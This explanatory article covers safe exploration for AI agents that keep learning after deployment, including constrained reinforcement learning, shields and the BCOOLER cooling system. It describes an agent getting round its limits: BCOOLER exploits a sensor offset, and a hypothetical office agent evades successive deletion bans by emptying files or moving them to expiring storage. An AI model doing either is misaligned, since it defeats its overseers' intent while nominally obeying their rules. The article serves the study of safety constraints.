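# Safe exploration by AI agents that keep learning after deployment

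## What is safe exploration after deployment?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm in the process. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing the results rather than by studying labelled examples. Developers have usually trained such programs before release and then stopped the learning. The problem is harder when an agent keeps learning after deployment, among patients or customers, because every trial is also a real action that can affect them.

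### Learning by trial

A robot might carry medicines and laboratory samples around a hospital and learn faster routes as it works. At each moment it is in some *state*, made up of its position, its battery level and what its cameras show. It chooses an *action*, such as turning left at a junction, then enters a new state and receives a number called the *reward*. The reward could be minus one for every second until the delivery arrives, so that quicker trips score higher.

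The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Learning means adjusting $\pi$ to raise the expected value of $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, the sum of future rewards, where a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. In this sum, a disaster differs from a slow trip only by the reward the designers assigned to it.

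Researchers often divide experience into *episodes*. One delivery, from loading to handover, would be an episode. In the laboratory, a *reset* follows each episode. The simulator returns the robot to the pharmacy door with a full battery and restores anything it knocked over.

Suppose the robot has taken the west corridor forty times, at an average of 90 seconds, and has never tried the east corridor, which would take 60. A policy that always picks the best route known so far will keep using the west corridor forever. To find the faster route, the robot needs *exploration*, which means taking an action partly to learn from it and not only for its expected result.

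The simplest method is epsilon-greedy choice. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the action it currently estimates to be best, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, one decision in a hundred is random. The method is crude, but the agent will eventually try every action.

Random exploration can also select harmful actions. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and one of the ten actions available at every step is ruinous, each decision has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting it. The chance of selecting it at least once is about 63% over 1,000 decisions and above 99% over 5,000. A smaller $\varepsilon$ delays the accident but also slows learning.

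### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Those figures would matter much less if the agent could always recover from its mistakes. An *irreversible mistake* is an action after which the agent no longer has access to the range of outcomes it could reach before. Researchers also call it a trap or, when it is severe, a catastrophe.

The definition has to refer to outcomes because an agent never returns to exactly the same situation. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, models deployment as a "history process", in which the agent's situation is the whole sequence of what it has done and observed, so it never recurs. A robot that has made its nine o'clock delivery and one that has rolled down a stairwell are both unable to return to their earlier situations, but only the one that fell has lost something it could have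 done tomorrow.

The Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, tends to come with assumptions that hide this difference. Behdin and colleagues name ergodicity (roughly, that no part of the world is closed off for good), stationarity (the world's rules stay the same) and the ability to reset or revisit states, and judge that these rarely hold in deployment. Researchers often score a continual learner by its average reward over the long run, which is meaningful only if the average does not depend on where the agent started. Irreversible failures and shutdowns break that condition because the agent cannot return to the states it could reach before.

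Resets are still normal in current experiments. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model streams of related tasks in four environments, including a simulated suite of apps in which the agent handles files by writing code. The model made sixteen attempts at a time, each in a fresh session. An attempt that wiped the wrong folder would count as one failure in sixteen, and the folder would be back for the next attempt. This is a sensible design for comparing ways of learning, and it is hard to see how they could have got clean measurements otherwise. But the resulting success rate counts a wrecked session the same as a merely unfinished one.

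### The problem as posed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, sorted by where things go wrong. Some arise because the designer has specified the wrong objective. Safe exploration problems can arise even when the objective is right, because the agent acts on too little knowledge. The task is to ensure that exploratory actions do not lead to "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". For example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

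The word "outweigh" implies a trade-off, so breaking a vase or two may be acceptable if the agent becomes a much better cleaner as a result. The trade-off is less straightforward when the mistake is irreversible, because an agent that has destroyed itself, or the thing it was looking after, may never get to use what it learned.

Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that common exploration methods are not designed to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration chooses actions at random. R-max, another standard method, assumes that actions the agent has not yet tried will bring high rewards, which makes untested hazards attractive to the agent. Methods that follow one exploratory plan over many steps could do even more harm. For example, a robot that carries out a plan to explore beyond the edge of a stairwell will go over it, while a robot moving at random nearby will often wander away from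 the edge.

### How agents go on learning after release

One way to avoid dangerous exploration after deployment is to train the agent beforehand and then stop its learning. Behdin and colleagues call this "train-then-fix", and their examples include the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons. A policy that nobody updates after deployment is called a *frozen policy*.

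The paper objects that the world keeps changing after the agent is frozen. The agent's actions change its surroundings, which also change on their own. People revise what they want, and situations arise that were not in training, such as the hospital opening a new wing. The paper limits its argument to deployments where a trustworthy reward signal is still available. This is a real restriction, because a hospital can easily time a delivery but may have no measure of how frightened a patient is.

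A *continual learner* is an agent whose policy keeps changing with experience after release. For agents built on large language models (LLMs), Mirtaheri and colleagues write the policy as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights (the numbers inside the network that training sets) and $c$ for the context (the text in front of the model when it acts). Experience can change behaviour through either. Text can stay in the context from earlier in the same session or return to it from storage, so in practice an agent can keep learning in three ways: through changed weights, through stored memory, and within one long context.

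It is still rare for a language model's weights to change after deployment. The AI publication Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn* that a frontier model's weights are frozen once it is deployed, so telling the model it did well in a chat doesn't change them. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* also describes language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts". The obstacles are practical. According to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), retraining after every session costs far too much, and fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions erodes a model's general abilities. Some companies still update deployed models for narrower jobs. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes producing a new version of its model from users' interactions every five hours, and the ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders with a policy that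 updates as it runs.

More radical proposals are still at the research stage. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights and improved its score on maths problems by at most 6.6 percentage points. The newspaper found no independent replication, and each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

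Stored memory, by contrast, is in common use. The system writes notes to a file or database outside the model, and software puts the relevant ones back into the context in a later session. In June 2026, OpenAI began giving paying ChatGPT users in the United States a new memory system that revises its notes over time, with free users to follow (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming" that organises Claude's memory and corrects mistakes in it.

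Memory can greatly improve an agent's performance even when its weights are fixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), such an agent kept a memory of verdicts on its work and of the corrections that followed. With the model Mistral Large, its success rate on a single try rose to 2.6 times that of a baseline that looked things up in a static store. If the notes in memory change what an agent does next, its policy has changed, and tests run on release day no longer cover the policy in use.

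An agent can learn within one long context without saving anything. When it works on a task for hours, its earlier attempts stay in its context, so a command that failed in one hour affects what it tries in the next. This too is now common. Transformer mentions several models that can hold one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The lesson is lost when the session ends unless something saved it, so some researchers would not call this continual learning. The definition in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) requires an update to the weights or to persistent state outside the model, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, also treat persistence as the defining feature of learning after deployment. The distinction is reasonable for measuring skill but matters less for safety, because an agent that tries something disastrous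 in the first hour of a session has done the damage whether or not any record of it survives.

It is less certain how well language models explore by these means. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite context can support exploration in deployment at all. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, replaying past attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. But the agent often skipped inspecting and checking the current task when it had past attempts to draw on, and the weight updates helped restore those habits. The experiment used one small model in resettable environments, so it is thin evidence about deployed agents, but it is a reason not to assume that experience makes an agent more careful.

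### Two agents and their experiments

The hospital robot is an agent that changes its weights. After each trip, it updates its estimate of how long the route takes. Some of its experiments are harmless, such as trying the east corridor at three in the morning, which wastes a few seconds at worst. Others cause problems that can be fixed. If the robot takes the service lift at the change of shift and jams the doors, an engineer spends an hour freeing them while lunches go cold. But some experiments cause harm that nobody can undo. If the robot takes a short cut through the emergency department and blocks a doorway as a team wheels in a patient in cardiac arrest, the patient dies because treatment is delayed by a minute.

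The second agent is an office assistant: a language model with fixed weights, access to a company's files and email, and a growing file of notes on how the company likes things done. It can try a new way of searching the shared drive without doing any harm. If it reorganises a project folder to see whether people find documents faster, it could break every link to them, and a colleague would have to spend an afternoon restoring the folder from backups. It could also email a supplier extra background to see whether that gets a quicker answer, and attach a spreadsheet that contains the staff's medical records. Once the supplier has opened the file, the company cannot make the contents private again.

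In both cases, the irreversible action looks much like the harmless one at the moment of choice. The doorway is empty on almost every trip, and a hundred quick passages through it will teach the robot that the short cut is a good route. The office agent attaches files all day. Whether an action can be undone may also depend on facts that the agent cannot see. Reorganising the folder can be undone only because somebody kept backups. If the backups had stopped running a month earlier, the same experiment could have destroyed a month's work.

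### Specified beforehand, or learned?

The first of two easily confused questions is whether people can write down, before release, which actions the agent must never try and which outcomes it must never cause. This *advance specification* requires somebody to think of the danger in time and express it in terms that the agent's sensors and software can check. A porter would understand "Do not obstruct an emergency", but for the robot, somebody must specify what an emergency looks like through a camera at knee height while there is still time for the robot to get out of the way.

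The other question is whether an agent can learn to avoid such actions without anybody listing them. Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could hard-code a defence against every failure in a complex domain. They gave the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The person needs very little prior knowledge, and no rule about tigers, to see which is safer. *Learned caution* here means careful behaviour in unfamiliar situations that comes from training rather than from a written rule.

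Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching caution about irreversible mistakes, because the agent learns to avoid an action by taking it and experiencing the result. It can learn from an irreversible mistake at most once, and only after the harm is done. The agent would have to learn caution from mistakes made in simulation, from other people's experience, or from smaller mishaps similar enough to the large one to serve as a warning. A hospital might well want both a rule that bars the robot from the emergency department and a robot that has learned to hesitate at doors nobody thought to prohibit.

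## How can unsafe actions be specified in advance?

Barring the hospital robot from the emergency department is about as simple as an advance specification gets, because the forbidden area can be marked on a map. Most dangers aren't tied to one place. Whether the robot hits somebody in a corridor depends on who else is there, and closing every occupied corridor to it would leave the hospital with very few deliveries. Researchers specify limits for such cases in two main ways. They assign a number to harm and cap the total, or they state a rule and use a model of the world to work out which actions could lead to breaking it. Engineers who have let learning programs run real equipment have used parts of both methods, along with a good deal of knowledge about the particular site and equipment.

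### A budget for harm

The first approach keeps harm separate from reward. At each step the agent receives a reward and also a *cost*, a number that records harm: 1 for a collision, say, and 0 otherwise. The designers choose a limit $d$ and look for the policy that earns the most reward without exceeding it:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward under the policy $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. A problem of this form is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It can include several costs, each with its own limit.

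*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constraints as the standard formulation of safe exploration, and gave two reasons not to use the simpler method of subtracting a penalty from the reward for every collision. First, designers cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the degree of safety they want. If it is too small, the agent learns dangerous behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing, like a robot that never leaves the pharmacy. Second, a fixed penalty can at best make the finished policy safe, and does not limit what happens during training. A limit is also easier to discuss, because a hospital manager can argue about 0.1 collisions a day, whereas hardly anyone has a view on how many seconds of delay a collision is worth.

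A common way of solving a CMDP uses a penalty all the same, but one that adjusts during training. The agent tries to increase

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of experience the algorithm compares the measured cost $\hat{J}_c$ with the limit and changes the price, with $\eta$ setting the size of the change:

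$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\bigr)$$

Suppose the hospital allows 0.1 collisions a day. A shortcut past the lifts saves the robot 34 seconds a day but causes a collision every second day on average, and without it the robot hits nothing. If $\lambda$ is the penalty per collision, the shortcut is worth taking while $0.5\lambda$ is less than 34, or $\lambda$ is below 68. Let $\lambda$ start at 0, let the step size $\eta$ be 50, and let the algorithm update $\lambda$ every ten days. While the robot uses the shortcut, its collision rate is 0.4 a day above the limit, so each update raises $\lambda$ by 20. After four updates $\lambda$ reaches 80 and the robot stops using the shortcut. By then forty days have passed and the robot has had about twenty collisions, while the limit would allow four.

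With no collisions, the robot is 0.1 collisions a day below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 5 every ten days, to 75, 70 and then 65. At 65 the short cut is the better choice again, so the robot takes it for ten days, $\lambda$ jumps to 85, and the cycle repeats. In the long run the robot uses the short cut a fifth of the time and averages exactly the limit of 0.1 collisions a day.

This arithmetic is idealised, since a real learner changes its policy gradually and measures its costs with noise. But it shows two features of the method. First, when the penalty on cost starts too low, the algorithm corrects it only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Designers could start with a high penalty, but they would need to know roughly how high, and the method was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Second, an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to incur as much cost as the limit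 allows.

### Averages, odds and single steps

The budget limits only the average. A robot with a limit of 0.1 collisions a day complies if it has none on 99 days and ten on the hundredth. A second robot that bumps into one trolley every tenth day has the same average, so a CMDP treats the two as equally safe, although most hospitals would not. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) makes the same criticism of expected return, since maximising it does not necessarily prevent rare, large losses.

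Designers can instead limit the probability of a bad day. A *chance constraint* requires that the total cost reach some level $C$ with probability at most $\delta$. If the hospital requires that no more than 5% of days contain any collision, the first robot passes, because only 1% of its days do, and the second fails with 10%. This constraint doesn't account for how far the cost exceeds $C$. A limit on the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes, does. It favours the second robot, which averages one collision a day over its worst 5% of days, while the first averages two. Choosing between these limits therefore requires deciding, before the robot starts work, whether frequent bad days matter more than rarer but worse ones.

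When a mistake is irreversible, it is natural to limit the probability that it ever happens. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, require the probability of entering an unsafe state before the task ends to be at most $\alpha$. They express this probability as an expected cost by using a flag that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 after the agent first enters an unsafe state. Each step costs 1 if the state is unsafe and the flag is still 1, and 0 otherwise. The total cost is then 1 if the agent ever enters an unsafe state and 0 if it never does, so its expected value is the probability of entering one. Methods built for expected costs can therefore handle this limit too.

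The tolerance still applies to each task separately. If the hospital accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per delivery and the robot makes 40 deliveries a day, the hospital should expect nearly fifteen disasters a year. Huh and Yang's learning algorithm also resets the environment whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. That is reasonable in their simulated tests, but a hospital can't do this.

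A stricter limit requires the expected cost of the agent's next action to be at most $d$ in every state, so the robot cannot cause more harm in one afternoon because it caused little on earlier days. If costs are never negative and $d$ is zero, the limit bans any action with a chance of causing immediate harm. It can still allow a harmless action that leads to a state where every available action is harmful.

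Some researchers have defined safety roughly as never entering a state from which the agent cannot return. Ray and colleagues consider this approach flawed because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Giving a patient the right medicine, for example, is irreversible but good. A useful specification has to distinguish the losses worth preventing from the changes the agent is meant to make, and reversibility alone cannot do that.

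### Counting violations while the agent learns

A limit that holds only at the end of training is of little use to an agent that never stops learning. Researchers were slow to measure whether limits held throughout training or only at the end. Some early papers on constrained learning compared methods by eye, preferring those whose cost curves had fewer or smaller spikes during training.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an attempt to standardise how safe exploration is measured. It is a suite of simulated environments with separate reward and cost signals, 18 for the benchmark and nine more for debugging. The layout changes at random every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe path. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final policy's reward, its cost, and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost over all of training.

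The last two measures can differ widely. On day 120 of the example above, the robot has avoided the short cut for forty days, and a test of its current policy would find no collisions. But it has had about 25 collisions since it started, a cost rate of 0.21 a day, or twice the limit. For a continual learner, the cost rate is the measure that matters, because it trains among the people it serves.

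Ray and colleagues tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms without constraints, the same two with Lagrange multipliers, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method that recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update. Results from the unconstrained versions confirmed that doing the task well did not ensure safety. The researchers were surprised that CPO performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. Because CPO has the more careful theory behind it, this result is a reason to measure violations directly rather than infer them from an algorithm's design.

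Later suites have extended the approach, including *GUARD* (2023), which builds on Safety Gym and aims to let researchers add new algorithms and tasks to one platform. Such suites record how often an agent breaks a limit, but they reset the world after every episode, so damage doesn't carry over to the next one.

OpenAI said it hoped for systems like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Cost limits alone do not achieve this, because the agent still learns which actions are costly by taking them. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on data-centre cooling, makes the same objection to the common practice of adding a penalty for overheating. To prevent even the first accident, the designers themselves have to supply the knowledge of which actions are unsafe.

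### Shields

A *shield* is a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions that could break a written rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from the rule and a simplified model of the world.

The pharmacy is at cell 1 and an open stairwell is at cell 6. Cell 5 slopes towards the stairs, so a robot standing there may roll over the edge whatever it does. At each step the robot can stay where it is, back up one cell or drive forward. Driving forward takes it one cell on a dry floor and two on a wet one.

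The designers first write the rule that the robot must never be in cell 6. Rules for shields are usually written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In that notation, the rule is $G(\text{cell} \neq 6)$, where $G$ means "always".

They then write the model, which needs no probabilities and lists every cell the robot might end up in for each starting cell and action. The robot cannot tell whether the floor is wet, so the model includes both results of driving forward. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the model to be coarse as long as it is conservative, meaning it leaves out nothing that could happen.

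The computation then treats the problem as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst result the model permits. It starts with all the cells where the rule holds, 1 to 5, and deletes any cell where every available action might take the robot out of the set. It deletes cell 5, because the robot may roll from there into cell 6 even if it stays put or backs up. It then checks cells 1 to 4 again. Staying put is safe in each of them, so all four remain. They form the *winning region*, from which the robot can keep to the rule forever. An action is permitted only if all its possible results lie inside this region.

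| Robot's cell | Driving forward may lead to | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | permits it |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | permits it |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | blocks it |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | blocks it |

Finally, if the learning algorithm picks "forward" in cell 3 while exploring, the shield overrides it with a permitted action, such as staying put. The robot can explore the remaining actions freely, and it never has to fall down the stairs to learn that moving forward there is unsafe.

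The rule mentions only cell 6, but the shield already intervenes in cell 3 because, unlike a limit on single steps, it takes later steps into account. This can also keep the robot from doing its job. If it has to deliver to a door at cell 4, it will stop at cell 3 when the floor is dry. It can reach cell 4 only by skidding there from cell 2 when the floor is wet. A moisture sensor would solve the problem, because with a model that includes the sensor's reading, the shield could allow the last step on dry days. In general, a less precise model makes the shield more restrictive.

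Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for three seconds. Water may flow in at up to two litres a second while none flows out, so opening the valve can add six litres before it can be closed. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Even this small problem leads to a game with 602 states. The game combines every state of the rule with every state of the model, so adding detail to either makes the computation larger.

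Designers can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after the learner, where it replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses. If the shield comes after, they must also decide how to train the learner when its action is replaced. They can penalize the proposed action, which trains the learner to propose something else but doesn't guarantee that it always will. Or they can give the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned, but then the learner may keep proposing the unsafe action indefinitely. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the learner may still propose unsafe actions.

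This is less of a drawback than it sounds for an agent that keeps learning, because the guarantee depends on the rule and the model, not the policy. The policy can change every night without weakening the guarantee. *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), likewise places a safety and control stage between every action the robot's models propose and the physical world.

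The guarantee depends on the model staying accurate. Suppose the hospital changes its floor polish and the robot can now slide three cells. Driving forward from cell 2 may take it to cell 5, and the shield will permit the move because its model doesn't include a three-cell slide. Alshiekh and colleagues make this condition explicit by counting anything that happens outside the model as a win for the shield in their game, so the proof covers only worlds that behave as the designers described. Behdin and colleagues object to frozen policies because the world keeps changing after release, and the same objection applies to a frozen model inside a shield.

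### Hand-written limits in working buildings

Cooling systems are one of the few cases where developers have let programs explore on live equipment and published the limits in full. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learned to control the air on a data-centre floor after a few hours of exploration. While exploring, it changed each fan speed and water valve by a random amount every 30 seconds. The developers made this acceptable by setting two limits by hand. Each control had to stay within a range that past operation had shown to be safe, and no single change could exceed a fixed size, because large jumps may wear out the hardware.

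Lazic and colleagues then compared three models of the floor by using each to control the cooling for about a day. They measured the average cost of power and water in the paper's own units, counting only the times when conditions were close to target. The cost was 110.2 with a model trained on three hours of random exploration, 117.9 with one trained on a week of ordinary operation, and 140.4 with one trained on three hours of always choosing the apparently best action. One day per model is not much evidence, and the water entering the cooling units was somewhat warmer during the third model's test. Still, the results suggest that exploration inside crude limits can give a controller information that a much longer record of normal operation lacks.

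In a larger experiment, Google handed over the cooling of whole data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that an algorithm that had previously made recommendations to staff was now running the cooling at several sites by itself. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the program discarded any action it had low confidence in and checked the rest against a list of constraints written by the operators. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own list. If something went wrong, control passed back to conventional rules, and the operators could take over at any time. Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, even though the team had accepted smaller savings by confining the program to a narrow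 range of settings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) will not count the data-centre program as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than a predictive controller. The survey instead counts a later project, which Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane ran it on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Its core algorithm was similar to the data-centre program's, and Luo and colleagues are unusually frank about how hard the limits were to write.

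The program, BCOOLER, retrained every day on the data collected so far. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 possible actions, each a combination of settings within their allowed limits. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and sensor readings for each action. The program added a margin to each predicted reading, equal to the spread of the ten predictions, and discarded any action for which the total crossed a limit. Actions with less certain effects therefore had to stay further from the limits. From the remaining actions, the program usually chose the one with the best predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it explored, choosing from the same remaining actions but counting uncertainty in an action's favour.

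BCOOLER relied on 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings. Facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong in a given situation, but they found it very difficult to list every constraint beforehand, which nobody had ever asked them to do. Some of their constraints contradicted each other, so at certain moments no action was permitted and BCOOLER had to hand control back to the building's existing rule-based controller. Others were too strict. When the engineers compared decisions, they found that the old controller did acceptable things that the constraints forbade BCOOLER to do, and they worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

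The designers also had to know how far ahead each danger lay. To protect the chillers, the plant could not switch them on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only fifteen minutes ahead, so the team used hand-written rules for that decision instead of the learner. The team had also wanted to avoid any hard or soft limits on the readings, because they could not guarantee that future readings would stay in bounds and found it very hard to get anyone to set a numerical penalty for violations. The CMDP was meant to remove this second difficulty, but it returned when real people had to supply the numbers.

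A limit can also fail to match what the people who set it intended. One constraint on BCOOLER capped the temperature of the main water supply at 45°F, as measured by a particular sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read two degrees higher, and BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and stay within the limit. Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and it may well have been. But BCOOLER had learned to keep the main sensor's reading within the limit, so if that sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have sent out water warmer than the operators meant to allow.

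BCOOLER and the old controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept sensor readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This is evidence that an agent can explore within written limits while people occupy the building. The setting was forgiving, though, because a room that gets too warm for an hour does little lasting harm, the team could tolerate small violations, and a competent controller was always ready to take over.

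### What has to exist before the first action

A limit on expected cost requires the least specification in advance. The designers need a signal that registers harm when it happens and a number for how much harm they will accept. They don't need a model of the world, but the agent learns about harm by causing it. A limit on the probability of disaster needs a definition of the unsafe states and a tolerance, and Huh and Yang's method also starts from an existing baseline policy. García and Fernández's method needs a baseline too. It adds small random changes to behaviour that is already safe and returns to that behaviour when the agent reaches unfamiliar states. Without the added randomness, the agent never crashes but also doesn't improve.

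A shield requires a rule written in terms that software can check, a model that covers everything the world might do, and a starting point from which the rule can still be kept. Engineers can sometimes get part of the model from records. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* fits a model to records of a data centre's past safe operation and uses it to make the smallest correction that keeps an action safe. The model has to extrapolate to unsafe conditions that are missing from those records, so it also incorporates knowledge of physics.

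The cooling projects also needed a safe fallback for when no action passed the safety checks, and they used the old controller. The hospital robot's obvious fallback is to stop, but stopping in a doorway can block an emergency team.

Critics of constrained learning say that it only replaces the problem of writing a good reward function with that of writing a good cost function. Ray and colleagues accept that somebody still has to supply the cost function, but reply that developers could train one on human judgements, just as they train reward functions. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product helps little with assembling another, while "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

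In the office assistant example, some rules are much easier to write than others. A rule that holds every attachment to an outside address until a person approves it takes a few lines of code and needs almost no model of the world. It would have held the spreadsheet that exposed the staff's medical records to the supplier. But it would also hold every invoice, and an employee who approves two hundred invoices a week may approve the spreadsheet too. A rule that holds only confidential attachments would avoid this, but the software would have to recognise medical records even in an unlabelled column of a budget.

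## Can a list of unsafe actions be complete?

Even a rule that recognised medical records perfectly would address only one of the ways the office agent can do lasting harm. The agent might also delete the only copy of a contract, pay a forged invoice or give an outsider access to the shared drive. Designers can write a rule for each danger as they think of it, but a *complete* list would have to cover every action they would consider unacceptable, in terms that software can check before the agent acts. The single rule "do no serious harm" would cover every such action, but software could not apply it without already having a way to identify harmful actions.

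Three claims support the view that such a list cannot be complete. Whether an action does harm depends partly on the circumstances. A deployed agent encounters circumstances that its designers did not foresee. And an agent that searches for high-scoring actions tends to find harmful ones that the list omits. All three claims apply to the office agent, though some more strongly than others.

### The same deletion can be routine or ruinous

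The same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the circumstances. Suppose the office agent is tidying the shared drive and deletes an old budget. If last night's backup contains the file, the deletion is routine. If the backups stopped a month ago, the company has lost the file. If a court has ordered the company to preserve its records, the deletion may break the law. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) gives the example of grasping a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, which might be right for a robot demolishing a wooden structure and wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

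Designers can try to write the circumstances into the rule, but the rule will still miss any relevant fact that nobody thought to include. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of combinations, because one rule can cover many of them. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a file can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and "never delete a file that has no backup" deals with half of them.

Classical AI researchers, who tried to express common sense in logical sentences, called this the *qualification problem*. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) illustrates it with a rowboat. To state when a rowboat will get someone across a river, one has to specify that the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always think of another requirement. McCarthy's example concerns when an action will succeed, but the same problem arises in stating when an action will be harmless. Deleting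 a file is harmless if it has a backup, the backup is readable, nobody plans to erase the backup next week, and so on.

In the part of the paper called *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy imagines giving someone the puzzle of getting six people across a river in a boat that seats two. The solver proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. Each correction rules out one idea but not the others he could think of.

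McCarthy's answer was a form of reasoning called circumscription. The program assumes that the only obstacles to using the boat are those that follow from what it knows, and it drops this assumption if it learns of another. He noted that outside puzzles the result is a conjecture, and that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it. A conjecture is usually good enough for actions that people can undo. But an agent that assumes a backup exists because it knows of no problem with the backups may not discover that the backup is missing until somebody asks for the file.

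### Dangers nobody foresaw

A list could still be complete in practice if the designers knew every relevant circumstance beforehand. Amodei and colleagues write that hard-coded avoidance works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Their example is a robot helicopter whose software overrides the learned policy and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They doubt that hard-coding will work as well for agents that may fail in far more ways, such as one running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

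An office agent that only renames scanned invoices in one folder resembles the helicopter. One with free access to the company's files is more like the power grid. The company might buy a rival that labels its confidential files differently, or take on a client who insists that no data leave the country. If a new manager starts keeping board papers in a folder called "temp", a rule that allows deletions there becomes dangerous, even though it was sensible at release and nobody has changed it.

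A rule can still work in circumstances its designers didn't foresee, though. "Do not strike a human" protects people the designers never imagined, and "send nothing outside without approval" covers clients the company has yet to meet. Such rules fail when the software can no longer tell what their terms apply to, as when the contents of "temp" are no longer temporary. The claim about unforeseen dangers is therefore strongest where harm has no stable sign that software can detect. Knowing the domain well helps less than one might hope, as BCOOLER's facility managers found.

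### Why small gaps can matter a great deal

An agent may often take the unsafe actions that a list misses, even if the list misses only a few. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives a reason. Suppose an agent ranks $X$ as the best thing to do, and the designers add a penalty $P$ to exclude it. The next-best option may be $X'$, the thing most similar to $X$ that does not trigger $P$.

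Suppose a manager rewards the office agent for freeing disk space. It deletes old project files, so the manager bans deletion. The agent then replaces the files with empty ones of the same name, which frees just as much space. When the manager bans that too, it moves the files to a free storage service that erases everything after thirty days. Like deletion, each new method earns the reward because the files no longer take up space.

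The risk from an incomplete list depends on how the agent chooses among the actions left. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to free the space, 1,000 of them harmful, and the list blocks 990 of the harmful ones. An agent that chooses at random from the rest does harm about 0.1% of the time. An agent that picks the highest-scoring option does harm every time if that option is one of the ten the list missed. This is likely when harmful options tend to score highly, as they do when destroying files is the quickest way to free space. If harm were unrelated to score, the optimising agent would be no more dangerous than the random one.

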